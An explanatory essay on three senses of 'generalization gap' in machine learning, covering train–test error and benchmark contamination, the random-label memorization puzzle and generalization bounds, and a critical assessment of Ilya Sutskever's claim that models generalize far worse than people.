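# Three meanings of "generalization gap" in machine learning

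## The difference between training error and test error

"Generalization gap" has three meanings in machine learning. The oldest is the difference between a model's error on the data it learned from and its error on new data. Another is the puzzle of why neural networks that can memorize random labels still do well on new data when trained on real labels. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), by Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues, showed this puzzle clearly. The most recent meaning comes from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who claimed on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that AI models do well on tests but generalize far worse than people.

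Explaining the oldest meaning requires a few terms. A model is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns an output, such as the word "cat". Its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, and a large neural network has billions of them. A loss function scores each output against the right answer. The simplest one gives 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so the average loss is the error rate. Training adjusts the parameters, usually in many small steps, to reduce the average loss on a collection of examples called the training set. Researchers hold back other examples, called the test set, to check the finished model.

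Practitioners hold examples back because a model can lower its training loss by fitting details that do not hold for new data, which is called overfitting. The *Generalization* chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* illustrates this with two students preparing for an exam. Ellie memorizes the answers to every past paper. Irene has a poor memory but is good at spotting patterns, and gets 90% of questions right. Ellie outscores Irene with 100% if the exam reuses old questions, but may freeze if the questions are new.

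Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht give the usual definition of the gap in their textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021). Suppose that examples, each an input X with its right answer Y, come at random from some fixed source. What one would like to know about a model f is its expected loss on an example from that source:

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}\,[\text{loss}(f(X), Y)]$$

Nobody can compute this exactly, because nobody has the whole source. The average loss on the n examples of the training set S is easy to compute:

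$$R_S(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{loss}(f(x_i), y_i)$$

The train–test gap is test error minus training error, $R(f) - R_S(f)$. Recent theory still uses this definition. For example, *Overfitting has a limitation* (2025) calls a large gap of this kind "overfitting".

A model can have a small gap and still perform poorly on new data. Suppose one model has 99% accuracy on its training set and 92% on new data, and another has 80% and 79%. The first has a gap of 7 points and the second a gap of 1 point, but the first makes 8 mistakes per hundred new examples and the second makes 21. A program that guesses at random among ten classes has an expected gap of zero and is wrong 90% of the time.

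Older papers sometimes use "generalization gap" for a difference in test accuracy between two networks. In *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (2016), Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues compared networks that updated their parameters after every 256 examples with networks that updated after each tenth of the training set. On one image task, both versions got over 99% of the training examples right, but test accuracy was 63.1% with small batches and 57.8% with large ones. Keskar and colleagues called this shortfall of about five points the generalization gap. They explicitly set aside the gap between training and test accuracy, which was about 36 points for the small-batch network. According to the survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), Elad Hoffer and colleagues found in *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) that the shortfall came from too few updates and that more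 updates could eliminate it.

### What a test set can measure

A test set gives a good estimate of R(f) for the same reason that a poll of a few thousand voters can give a good estimate of a national vote. Fix the model. Each fresh example is then like a toss of a biased coin that lands on "wrong" with probability R(f), and the test error is the share of tosses that landed that way. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits how far the share can stray:

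$$P\big(|\text{test error} - R(f)| \ge \epsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2n\epsilon^2}$$

With n = 10,000 and the right-hand side set to 0.05, solving for ε gives $\sqrt{\ln 40 / 20{,}000}$, or about 0.0136. So 10,000 fresh examples are enough to estimate the error rate to within about 1.4 percentage points with 95% confidence, however many parameters the model has. Halving that margin takes four times as many examples.

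The calculation fails on the training set because the inequality requires a model chosen independently of the examples, and training chooses the model for doing well on those examples. A test score is therefore trustworthy only if the test examples come from the same source as the training data and had no influence on the model.

Test data can influence model development to different degrees. If a laboratory fixes 1,000 models before testing them all on the same 10,000 examples, a version of the same argument still bounds the error in all the estimates at once, to within about 2.3 percentage points. This guarantee no longer applies when researchers use one model's test score to design the next model.

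### New test sets for old benchmarks

Image researchers had been doing roughly that for a decade when Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tested how much harm it had done. They built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two of the most heavily used benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks for scoring and comparing models) in image classification, and followed the original procedures as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10, they drew 2,000 images from the same larger collection as the original, and two graduate students took the place of the original labellers. For ImageNet, they gathered Flickr photographs uploaded in a similar period and gave paid online workers the original labelling task. They then chose 10,000 photographs to match the old test set on "selection frequency", the share of workers who had picked an image as an example of its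 class.

Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the top model went from 82.9% to 72.2%. Chance could account for about a point. The remaining explanations were years of tuning against the old test images and a distribution shift, meaning a difference between the sources of the old and new data.

Recht and colleagues found that the ranking of models hardly changed on the new test sets, and that each point gained on the old test set went with about 1.1 points on the new ImageNet set and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 set. This is evidence against tuning as the cause of the drop, because tuning should have hurt later models most, since they came after more rounds of it, and made progress on the old test set fade on the new one. Recht and colleagues also assembled three ImageNet test sets from the same pool of correctly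 labelled photographs, changing only the rule for choosing among them. Average accuracy was 2 points above the original score on the images that workers had selected most often and 12 points below it on the frequency-matched images, so this seemingly minor choice moved the results by 14 points.

This is good evidence against the worst kind of overfitting to the test set, though it cannot exclude a loss from tuning that affects all models equally, as the original researchers acknowledged. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) supports their main suspicion. Asking about ten workers per image gives only a noisy estimate of selection frequency, so some hard Flickr photographs scored high by chance and were matched with easier ImageNet ones. When Engstrom and colleagues asked 40 workers about each image, the average selection frequency was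 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new. After they corrected for this bias, only 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained, give or take 1.5. Most of the drop came from a test set that was harder than its makers had intended. A slight mismatch in a careful replication had shifted the scores by several times the sampling margin.

### Test items in the training data

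Test examples influence a model most directly when they are in its training data, which researchers call contamination. This is a constant risk in pre-training, the first stage of training a language model, in which it learns to predict a very large body of text. Much of that text comes from the web, as do many benchmark questions and their answers, so the model may be tested on questions it has already seen.

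*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) gives a clear example of test-set leakage. Researchers at Xinxu AI and GAIR gave four public base models (models released straight after pre-training) a few solved examples and one test question, then let each model keep writing after its answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base often continued with the next questions of the test set, in order and with the right answers, though none of this was in the input. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, it even reproduced the original's typo "examble". The researchers counted an item as leaked only if the complete question, any options or context, and the reference answer all matched. By that rule, ERNIE leaked 96.3% of HumanEval, 85.4% of the science questions in OpenBookQA and 80.1% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The researchers then recomputed each model's average over 20 benchmarks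 with every leaked item marked wrong.

| Base model | HumanEval items leaked | Average score | Average with leaked items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.17 | 68.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 77.95 | 76.48 |

The adjustment moves ERNIE from first place to last. Its new score of 68.55 is not its true score, because the adjustment gives no credit for leaked questions that the model could have answered anyway. On HumanEval its adjusted score is 3.66 out of 100, which is a poor measure of how well ERNIE writes programs. A low count of leaked questions also doesn't prove that the data is clean, since a model may have trained on an item without reciting it in this probe.

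*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measured how much a leak changes a test score, which is a separate task from detecting the leak. It used 2,048 new four-choice tasks whose correct answers depended on a secret pairing that no one could work out from the task. Singh trained two versions of each model, giving each version the secrets for half the tasks, and compared them on the same tasks. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.22 to 10.66 percentage points from a base of about 25%, the level expected from guessing. This effect is surprisingly modest, given that the training data repeated each record 32 times.

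Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) found much larger effects in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*. They pre-trained small language models on text containing anywhere from 0 to 3,162 copies of MATH, a test set of competition problems. Scores stayed near those of clean models with up to ten copies, but jumped to the ceiling at around 100. The gains vanished when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, so the models had memorized passages without learning any mathematics from them. Singh's gains survived rewording, presumably because those models had learned which choice goes with which key, a fact they could use in any phrasing. How much a leak inflates a score therefore depends on how often the items appeared and on what there was to memorize.

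### Models that see most text only once

The train–test gap is less informative for large language models than it was for image classifiers. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) notes that most pre-training runs make only about one pass through their text. At each step of such a run, the model predicts a batch of text, and the training program records the loss before updating the parameters. Because the text is new to the model when it makes the prediction, the recorded training loss is already an error on fresh text, and held-out text from the same source will give nearly the same number. For simple linear models, Hardt and Recht prove that one pass of training reduces R(f) directly, without any need to compute R_S(f).

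Standard precautions against overfitting are unnecessary when a model is trained in one pass over the data. One such precaution is dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that models trained in one pass did better without it.

Overfitting returns when developers run short of text and repeat it. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) tracked 100 passes over the same text, with very little data for the size of the model. The loss on held-out text was lowest at pass 16 and rose afterward. The point at which held-out loss starts to rise depends on the type of text and on how much of it there is per parameter. In the main comparison of *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026), about four passes were best for general web text and about three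 for computer code. Repetition doesn't always produce a wide gap between training and held-out loss. After about 14 passes over a set of Wikipedia articles, one of the small models in *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) had a loss of 3.39 on its training text and 3.52 on held-out text.

Training on a text even once can lower a model's later loss on it. Schaeffer and colleagues found that, for most of their models, including one copy of the MATH test set in the training data pushed the loss on that test set below the lowest loss they had estimated for training without it, even with unlimited computing power. A recorded training loss close to the loss on fresh text therefore shows only that the text was new to the model when the loss was recorded, not that the model memorized none of it.

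The gap also doesn't measure what people want from these models. Pre-training scores a model on predicting the next piece of text, while users want working programs and correct answers, and benchmarks test for those. Hardt and Recht warn that the theory of the gap covers only new examples from the same source, and that models with a small gap can fail badly after slight changes in their environment. For example, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested Kimi-K3.1-Pro as a coding agent on 89 programming tasks from an existing benchmark, and it succeeded in 83.8% of attempts. On versions with slightly altered requirements or starting code, it succeeded in 68.0%. Some of the altered tasks may be harder, but a train–test gap measured on pre-training text would not predict a drop like that.

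## Why networks that can memorize random labels still generalize

Large neural networks often reach zero training error and still predict well, although statisticians have long expected a model family that can fit anything to generalize badly. If a family can match any set of labels, a perfect fit to the training set is no evidence of a real pattern, because some model in the family would have fitted just as well without one. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) quotes a standard textbook's warning that a model with zero training error will typically generalize poorly.

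### A bound from counting models

The classical expectation has a simple mathematical form. Take a family H containing a finite number of models, |H|. For one model fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality says that the training error understates R(f) by ε or more with probability at most $e^{-2n\epsilon^2}$. Training uses the data to pick the model, so a guarantee has to cover every model it might have picked. The chance that at least one of them is off by ε is at most |H| times as large. Setting that product equal to δ and solving for ε gives a bound that holds for the whole family at once, with probability at least 1 − δ:

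$$R(f) - R_S(f) \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With a family of a million models and 50,000 training examples, the bound limits the train–test gap to 1.3 percentage points at 95% confidence. A network with 1.65 million parameters trained on the same 50,000 examples is overparameterized, meaning that it has more parameters than training examples, in this case about 33 times as many. If each parameter takes 32 bits, the network takes 52.8 million bits, so the family has up to 2 to the power of 52.8 million members and ln|H| is about 36.6 million. The bound is then about 19, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1. Reducing it to 0.1 would require about 1.8 billion examples.

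A network can still do well when the bound is useless. Training may reach only a small, well-behaved part of the family, and counting just the models in that part would then give a much better bound.

### The random-label experiment

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang and colleagues tested that possibility. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes, and then on a copy with every label replaced by a random one. A picture of a dog might be labeled "airplane" throughout training. They kept the same network, settings and training method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the parameters after each small random batch of examples.

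Two of the networks, small versions of Inception and AlexNet, were convolutional, meaning that they apply the same pattern detectors all over the image. The others were plain networks with one or three hidden layers. These are their accuracies in percent:

| Network | Parameters | True labels, training | True labels, test | Random labels, training | Random labels, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
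| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100.0 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100.0 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100.0 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| One hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 100.0 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

All the networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly but did no better than guessing on the test set. Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer. On ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels and got 0.11% of test images right. With true labels, it scored 99.53% on the training set and 59.80% on the test set.

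The researchers also altered the CIFAR-10 images. In one experiment they shuffled the pixels of every image in the same way, in another they shuffled each image differently, and in a third they replaced the images with random noise. Inception reached zero training error in all three. The researchers published only training curves for these runs, but no model could beat guessing on new noise images, because the pixels carry no information about the label. When they randomized only a fraction of the labels, the networks again fitted all the training data, and test error rose steadily to 90% as the fraction increased.

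All the results in the table come from runs without explicit regularization, meaning anything deliberately added to training to discourage too close a fit. Common forms are dropout, weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) and data augmentation (training on randomly cropped or recoloured copies of the images). Many researchers had credited regularization with making overparameterized models work. With random cropping and weight decay, Inception's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 89.05%, only 3.3 points higher than without them. On ImageNet the difference was larger, 77.84% with regularization and 59.80% without, and data augmentation alone accounted for most of it. Regularization usually didn't prevent memorization. The ImageNet network still fitted 91.18% of the random labels with dropout and weight decay on, although AlexNet failed to fit random CIFAR-10 labels with weight decay on.

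Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with only 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n distinct points in d dimensions. The construction uses d weights to project the points onto a line, which puts them in order. Each of the n hidden units has a threshold just before one of the points and outputs zero for every point below that threshold. The first point then activates only the first unit, the second point activates the first two, and so on. One can set the first unit's output weight to fit the first label, then the second unit's weight to fit the second label without changing the output for the first point, and continue to the last point. For 50,000 images of 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, this takes 102,352 weights, about a sixteenth of the number in the small Inception network.

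### What the experiment rules out

The argument against the classical explanation runs as follows:

1. A bound that depends only on the network family, the training procedure and the number of examples has the same value for true labels as for random ones.
2. On random labels, the small Inception network has a gap of about 90 points, so a valid bound of this kind must be at least about 0.9.
3. On true labels, the same network has a gap of about 14 points.
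4. Such a bound therefore cannot explain why the gap on true labels is so small.

By this argument, several standard measures fail to explain why networks generalize. The VC dimension of a family is the largest number of points that it can label in every possible way. Rademacher complexity measures how well the family can fit random labels, which is nearly what the random-label experiment tests. Uniform stability measures how much replacing one training example can change the loss in the worst case, whatever the labels are. Bansal, Kaplun and Barak (2020) write in *Understanding generalization requires rethinking deep learning?* that training performance could reveal "nothing at all" about test performance. Parameter counts don't explain the differences between architectures either. The network with three hidden layers is about the size of Inception and fits the training set equally well,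 but its gap on true labels is 48 points.

A network that can memorize random labels can still generalize when trained on real ones. Inception got 85.75% of new CIFAR-10 images right, while a network that stored the training images and guessed on all others would get about 10%. A network can also memorize and generalize at the same time. *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) cites evidence that high test accuracy can require memorization. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020), training a network on random labels first sometimes helped and sometimes hurt when it was then trained on fresh images with real labels.

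The experiment also does not refute any theorem. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that the classical results give conditions for a guarantee that holds for every possible source of data. A family too rich for that guarantee may still do well on particular sources, such as photographs.

### Patterns first, noise later

If networks memorized real data the way they memorize noise, all examples should be about equally hard to learn. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues tested this in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) by training a network from 100 random starting points, each time for one pass through the data. On real data, the network got many examples right almost every time and others wrong almost every time. When noise replaced the images, how often the network got each example right varied only about as much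 as chance would produce.

Arpit and colleagues then corrupted between 20% and 80% of the training labels. Accuracy on held-out examples peaked before the network had fitted its training set and fell as it went on to fit the wrong labels, so the network learned the shared patterns first. Dropout slowed the memorization of random labels while barely reducing accuracy on real data. Because the same network and training procedure behave so differently on real and random data, it is hard to describe a network's capacity without mentioning the data. But these results don't fully explain why the network learns in this order, and they conceded that it was still unclear why networks able to fit noise find solutions that generalize.

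### Choosing among perfect fits

An overparameterized model can fit the training set perfectly with many different parameter settings, and some generalize far better than others. Implicit bias is a training method's built-in tendency towards some of these settings. Zhang and colleagues worked out an example for linear models, which multiply each input number by a weight and add up the results. If SGD starts with all weights at zero, each update adds a multiple of a training example, so the final weights are a combination of training examples. Only one such combination fits every label exactly, and it has the smallest norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights) of all the perfect fits. Small weights keep the output from changing sharply when the input changes a little.

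This bias can work well. A minimum-norm model of this kind had a test error of 1.2% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, without any regularization. But the norm is a poor guide to which model will do better. Preprocessing the images halved the error even though it raised the norm from about 220 to 390.

A preference for small norms can also explain why making a model bigger sometimes helps. Belkin and colleagues fitted 10,000 handwritten digits with weighted sums of random features, which are fixed random functions of the image. As they added features, test error fell and then rose, as the textbooks predict, and peaked at 10,000 features, where the model could only just fit the training set. With still more features, the error fell again, below its earlier minimum. They named this curve "double descent". At the peak, the model has essentially one way to fit the data and must use the weights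 that fit requires, however large. Extra features allow many more ways to fit the data perfectly, including smoother ones. In a small example with ten data points, a perfect fit with 40 features had a norm of about 695, while one with 4,000 features had a norm of about 159.

*More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) describes how adding examples can make a model of fixed size worse by moving it towards the peak of the double descent curve. It also reports that Nakkiran and colleagues had demonstrated the effect in modern deep networks. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) says the curve can appear over training time as well as model size, and illustrates this with networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 15% of the labels wrong.

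Fitting wrong labels perfectly ought to do some damage, and Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when the damage is negligible. Their answer concerns the directions in which the inputs vary. Let k be the number of important directions, in which they vary a lot, and R the effective number of all the others. Up to a constant factor, noise in the labels adds this much to the expected squared error of the minimum-norm fit:

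$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{k}{n} + \frac{n}{R}\right)$$

Here σ² is the variance of the noise. With 1,000 examples, 10 important directions and an effective 100,000 others, the bracket equals 0.02. Fitting the noise spreads its effect across many directions in which new inputs barely vary, so predictions on those inputs hardly change. This requires far more directions than examples, so the overfitting is harmless only when the model is heavily overparameterized.

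These conditions are hard to meet. *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting* (2022) shows that the effect generally disappears in linear regression once the true relationship isn't linear. Overfitting wasn't harmless in the random-label experiment either, since the networks' test error rose with every increase in wrong labels.

### Bounds for the network that training finds

After the random-label experiment, many theorists tried to rescue the classical approach by restricting the family to networks that training reaches, such as those with small weights. This approach still relied on uniform convergence, which requires training error to be close to true error for every model in the family at once. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found a serious problem with the resulting bounds when they trained five-layer networks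 on handwritten digits, updating the weights after each example. By their fitted rates, ten times as much training data cut the test error by about 63% but made the bounds almost five times larger, because the weights had moved further from their starting values.

Nagarajan and Kolter also built a task in which uniform convergence fails. Points in 1,000 dimensions lay on two spheres, one for each class, with radii of 1 and 1.1. A trained network classified fresh points well. They then moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label, which gave a data set with the same distribution as a fresh sample. The network misclassified every point in it. A uniform bound must hold for such samples too, so it must be close to 1, even if it covers only the networks that training produces. They conjecture that the boundary between classes is simple overall but has tiny distortions around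 the training points. Their result does not rule out uniform convergence for networks trained with explicit regularization.

Another approach gives each model its own bound. Before looking at the data, assign every model f a weight P(f), with the weights adding up to at most 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model satisfies

$$R(f) \le R_S(f) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/P(f)) + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

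Giving every model the same weight, 1/|H|, produces the counting bound. If models with shorter descriptions get more weight instead, a network whose file compresses to C bits can have ln(1/P(f)) of roughly 0.69C. The bound then depends on the compressed size of the network that training found. With 50,000 training examples, a network with no training errors and a compressed size of 10,000 bits would have an error rate of at most about 26% on new examples, with 95% confidence.

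This bound distinguishes real labels from random ones. Fifty thousand random ten-way labels contain about 166,000 bits, so a network that reproduces them all almost certainly cannot be compressed below that size. The bound then exceeds 1, as it should. PAC-Bayes bounds extend the idea to a distribution over networks. If many nearby parameter settings work about equally well, the description takes fewer bits because it needn't specify one exactly.

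*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) reports that Lotfi and colleagues used such methods to prove an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10 for a network with millions of parameters. This is a real guarantee, unlike the counting bound of 19, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1. Nagarajan and Kolter showed that PAC-Bayes bounds also fail on tasks they constructed, but the bounds can still work on CIFAR-10 because their tightness depends on the network and the data.

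### Whether the puzzle is special to deep learning

Wilson argues that neural networks are not the only models that can fit random labels and still generalize. A polynomial of degree 150, trained with larger penalties on higher powers, fits simple data with a simple curve and can also fit pure noise perfectly. A Gaussian process, a much older kind of statistical model, reproduces the CIFAR-10 results with partly random labels. Wilson traces double descent back to at least 1989, and Belkin and colleagues also found it in random forests, which average many decision trees. Wilson explains all these cases by a flexible family of models combined with a soft preference for simple solutions.

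A preference for solutions that generalize can arise without SGD. Wilson cites Chiang and colleagues (2022), who drew parameters at random until they found a network with low training loss, and got test results competitive with SGD's. Wilson argues that this happens because parameter settings that generalize well take up far more of the parameter space than settings that fit the training data but generalize badly.

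Zhang, Bengio and colleagues had already noted in their original paper that generalization is hard to explain even for linear models. Their 2021 update, *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, acknowledged the new bounds and double descent but said that a full mathematical account "remains challenging". Wilson complains that it gave PAC-Bayes a single sentence. Wilson has the better case in arguing that the ability to memorize noise and still generalize well is not peculiar to neural networks, since much simpler models do both.

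It is less clear whether simplicity explains the success. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that a model's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it, and that a compression bound is tight only if the models that fit the data happen to have short descriptions in that language. The theorem holds for any choice of weights, but the usefulness of the resulting bound depends on regularities in real images. So the bound can certify a trained network's generalization without explaining why training on photographs produces a compressible network. Wilson also calls it an open question why larger networks seem to have a stronger bias towards compressible solutions, and says that neural networks' ability to learn useful representations of their inputs efficiently is relatively distinctive and not fully understood.

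The original puzzle matters less for large language models. Many of them are not overparameterized, as Wilson notes, and when a model is trained on most of its text only once, there is no perfect fit to explain. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) adds that double descent generally doesn't appear in studies of how language models improve with size. Compression bounds still apply to these models, and Wilson reports that researchers have obtained informative ones for models with billions of parameters.

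## Sutskever's claim that models generalize far worse than people

In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever*, published on 25 November 2025, Sutskever said that models "somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people", and he singled this out as the most fundamental point. His claim compares AI models with people, so it doesn't involve a model's error on its own training data. Sutskever co-wrote the 2012 paper on AlexNet, an image classifier that helped start the deep learning boom. He later served as chief scientist of OpenAI, and left in 2024 to found Safe Superintelligence (SSI).

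In the interview, Sutskever spoke of "inadequate" and "unreliable" generalization but never used the phrase "generalization gap". "Human–model gap" is a clearer name for what he described.

### High scores and a bug that keeps coming back

Sutskever found it confusing that models did very well on hard evals (benchmarks) while their economic impact seemed to lag far behind. He gave an example from programming. A user asks a model to fix a bug, and the model apologizes and introduces a second one. When the user points out the second bug, the model apologizes again and brings back the first. The user can keep alternating between the two.

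He had two possible explanations. The one he called more whimsical is that reinforcement learning (RL) may narrow a model's focus so much that it fails at basic things. In RL, a model learns by trial and error. A program scores its attempts, and training makes better-scoring behaviour more likely.

The other explanation is that evals influence which RL tasks companies choose. Pre-training uses all the text a company can get, so nobody has to decide what to include, but people have to design the tasks for RL. Sutskever had heard that every company has teams doing this. Those teams want the model to score well on evals on release day, so they take inspiration from the evals, probably without meaning to. Patel joked that the researchers were the ones doing the reward hacking, which means raising a score without achieving what the score was meant to measure.

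This differs from contamination, because the model may never see a test question. It also can't explain the mismatch on its own, because if models carried skills over well, practice on eval-like programming tasks would make them better at everyday programming too. Sutskever's explanation therefore combined the choice of tasks with weak generalization. Patel suggested that companies could either keep adding more varied tasks or look for a training method that lets a model learn from one task and improve at others. Enough variety would make weak generalization matter less, because fewer situations would be new to the model.

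The economic observation is weak evidence for any of this. Businesses can take years to reorganize around a new technology, even one that generalizes well, and Sutskever admitted that nobody really understands what "real-world performance" means. The observation is also dated. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, reports in *Personal Statement on AI Risk* (2026) that models have dramatically accelerated coding, although other parts of AI research, such as designing and interpreting ambiguous experiments, remain bottlenecks. The alternating bugs are better evidence, since a programmer who could pass the same tests would rarely behave that way, but they are an anecdote about the models of 2025.

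### The two students

Sutskever used an analogy to make the mismatch less surprising. One student wants to be the best competitive programmer, practises for 10,000 hours, solves every available problem, memorizes the proof techniques and becomes one of the best. Another student thinks competitive programming is cool, practises for perhaps 100 hours and also does really well. Patel thought the second student would have the better career, and Sutskever agreed. He said models are like the first student but more extreme, because developers collect every competitive programming problem ever written, generate variations and train on all of them.

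Patel then asked what the second student had been doing before those 100 hours. Sutskever answered that such people have "it", and that he had known one when he was an undergraduate.

That answer exposes a problem with the analogy. The second student did well after a hundredth of the practice, so we know this student is unusually talented and would probably have a better career even if the 10,000 hours did the first student no harm. The analogy therefore fits equally well with the view that heavy practice makes a learner narrow and the view that some learners get more out of each hour. A company that held the first view would change its RL tasks, while one that held the second would need a different learning algorithm. Sutskever seems to believe some of both, but his claim that people generalize far better than models depends on the second.

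Patel also suggested that pre-training might already amount to 10,000 hours of practice for the model, because the relevant material is somewhere in the text. Sutskever didn't accept the comparison. He said the strengths of pre-training are that there is so much data and that nobody has to select it, and he doubted that pre-training has any human counterpart.

### Sample efficiency, teaching and robustness

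Patel divided the claim into two parts. One is sample efficiency, meaning how few examples or attempts a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. The other is how easy it is to teach the learner what one wants. A senior researcher can mentor a junior one by talking, sharing code and showing how to think about a problem, whereas RL developers generally have to build a series of exercises with automatically checkable answers. Sutskever added robustness, or how well a skill holds up when conditions change, and called human robustness "really staggering".

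How much data a model needs to learn a skill is separate from how reliably it applies that skill in new conditions. One model might need a million examples to learn to read X-rays and then read them reliably in every hospital, while another might learn the same skill from a hundred examples and fail on images from an unfamiliar scanner. Showing that models need a lot of data therefore doesn't establish that they are brittle.

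Part of Sutskever's account of human learning rests on value functions. In the simplest form of RL, a model may take hundreds of thousands of steps before it produces a solution. It gets one score at the end, and training applies that score to every step, including good steps in an attempt that failed. A value function estimates partway through how well the task is going:

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\,[\text{final score} \mid s]$$

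If losing a piece cuts a chess player's chance of winning from 60% to 30%, the player can tell that the move was a mistake without finishing the game. Similarly, a model that gives up on an approach to a math problem after a thousand steps could learn at that point to avoid the decision that led there. Patel mentioned an objection from a paper on DeepSeek's R1 model, that half-finished solutions vary so much that their value may be hard to learn. Sutskever replied that this objection showed a lack of faith in deep learning.

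Sutskever suggested that people start with a good value function. A teenager learning to drive can tell immediately how badly it is going, without an external score. Emotions may be part of this. Sutskever recalled reading about a man who lost his emotions through brain damage. The man stayed articulate and did fine on tests, but took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. This is weak evidence, because it is a single case retold from memory and the injury may have damaged more than emotion.

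Sutskever said that anything a model can do with a value function, it can also do without one, only more slowly. Better value functions would therefore improve sample efficiency, but they would not obviously improve robustness. A value function is learned, so a network that generalizes badly will produce wrong estimates of how well it is doing in unfamiliar situations. The human value function impressed Sutskever because it rarely goes wrong, apart from exceptions such as addiction.

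### The argument from evolution

Comparing a person with a newly initialized network seems unfair, because people inherit a great deal. Sutskever took this seriously. He cited a point he attributed to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, that people learn to drive after about ten hours of practice, and then undercut it. At the age of five, he said, he could already recognize cars well enough to drive, and evolution may deserve the credit for that. His argument then goes as follows:

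1. Evolution may explain why people are so good at seeing, hearing and moving, because their ancestors needed these skills for hundreds of millions of years.
2. Mathematics and programming are far too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them.
3. People still learn mathematics and programming quickly and reliably, compared with models.
4. So people may simply have "better machine learning, period".

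Sutskever hedged the conclusion with "probably" and "might". He mentioned language at first but relied mostly on mathematics and programming. That is sensible, because language is old enough for evolution to have shaped the brain for it.

The most questionable step in Sutskever's argument is the inference that people must have a better learning method because they are good at recently invented skills. Evolution didn't prepare people for algebra specifically, but it may have given them general abilities that algebra uses, such as a sense of quantity and space, a capacity for language, and an urge to imitate and ask why. Sutskever could accept much of this, since an inherited general ability to learn is close to what he means by better machine learning. The objection weakens his argument only if people inherit a large stock of built-in knowledge.

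The human genome is probably too small to hold a large stock of inborn knowledge. It has about 3 billion letters at two bits each, or roughly 750 megabytes, and only some of that concerns the brain. A model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes, more than 2,000 times as much. Sutskever likewise said that evolution has given people "a small amount of the most useful information possible". But a small amount of information can still be very hard to find. Evolution took billions of years of trial and error to produce this information, so its small size doesn't mean that engineers will find an equivalent soon.

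Some people therefore compare pre-training with evolution. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told Patel in a February 2026 interview that pre-training falls somewhere between evolution and human learning, since a model, unlike a brain, starts from random numbers. On this view, it is misleading to count all of a model's training text but leave out what evolution contributed to a person. This is a good objection to simple comparisons of how many words each has seen, but it is less effective against Sutskever's broader claim. If pre-training did for a model what evolution did for people, a pre-trained model should be able to learn a new profession about as fast as a person does. Selsam writes that models are instead frozen once they are in use and learn "only superficially after that". Sutskever's own answer was that a fifteen-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of the pre-training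 data and knows much less, but knows it more deeply.

It is also doubtful that people learn mathematics quickly and reliably. School mathematics takes about twelve years, and many people finish it unable to handle fractions. People also designed mathematical notation, programming languages and lessons to suit human minds, and would have dropped any topic that no student could follow from the curriculum. Mathematics and programming therefore favour human learners for reasons unrelated to genes. But models train on the same textbooks, and on far more of them than any student reads. They don't get a teacher who notices their confusion and picks the next exercise accordingly, although Patel thinks they would struggle to use such teaching.

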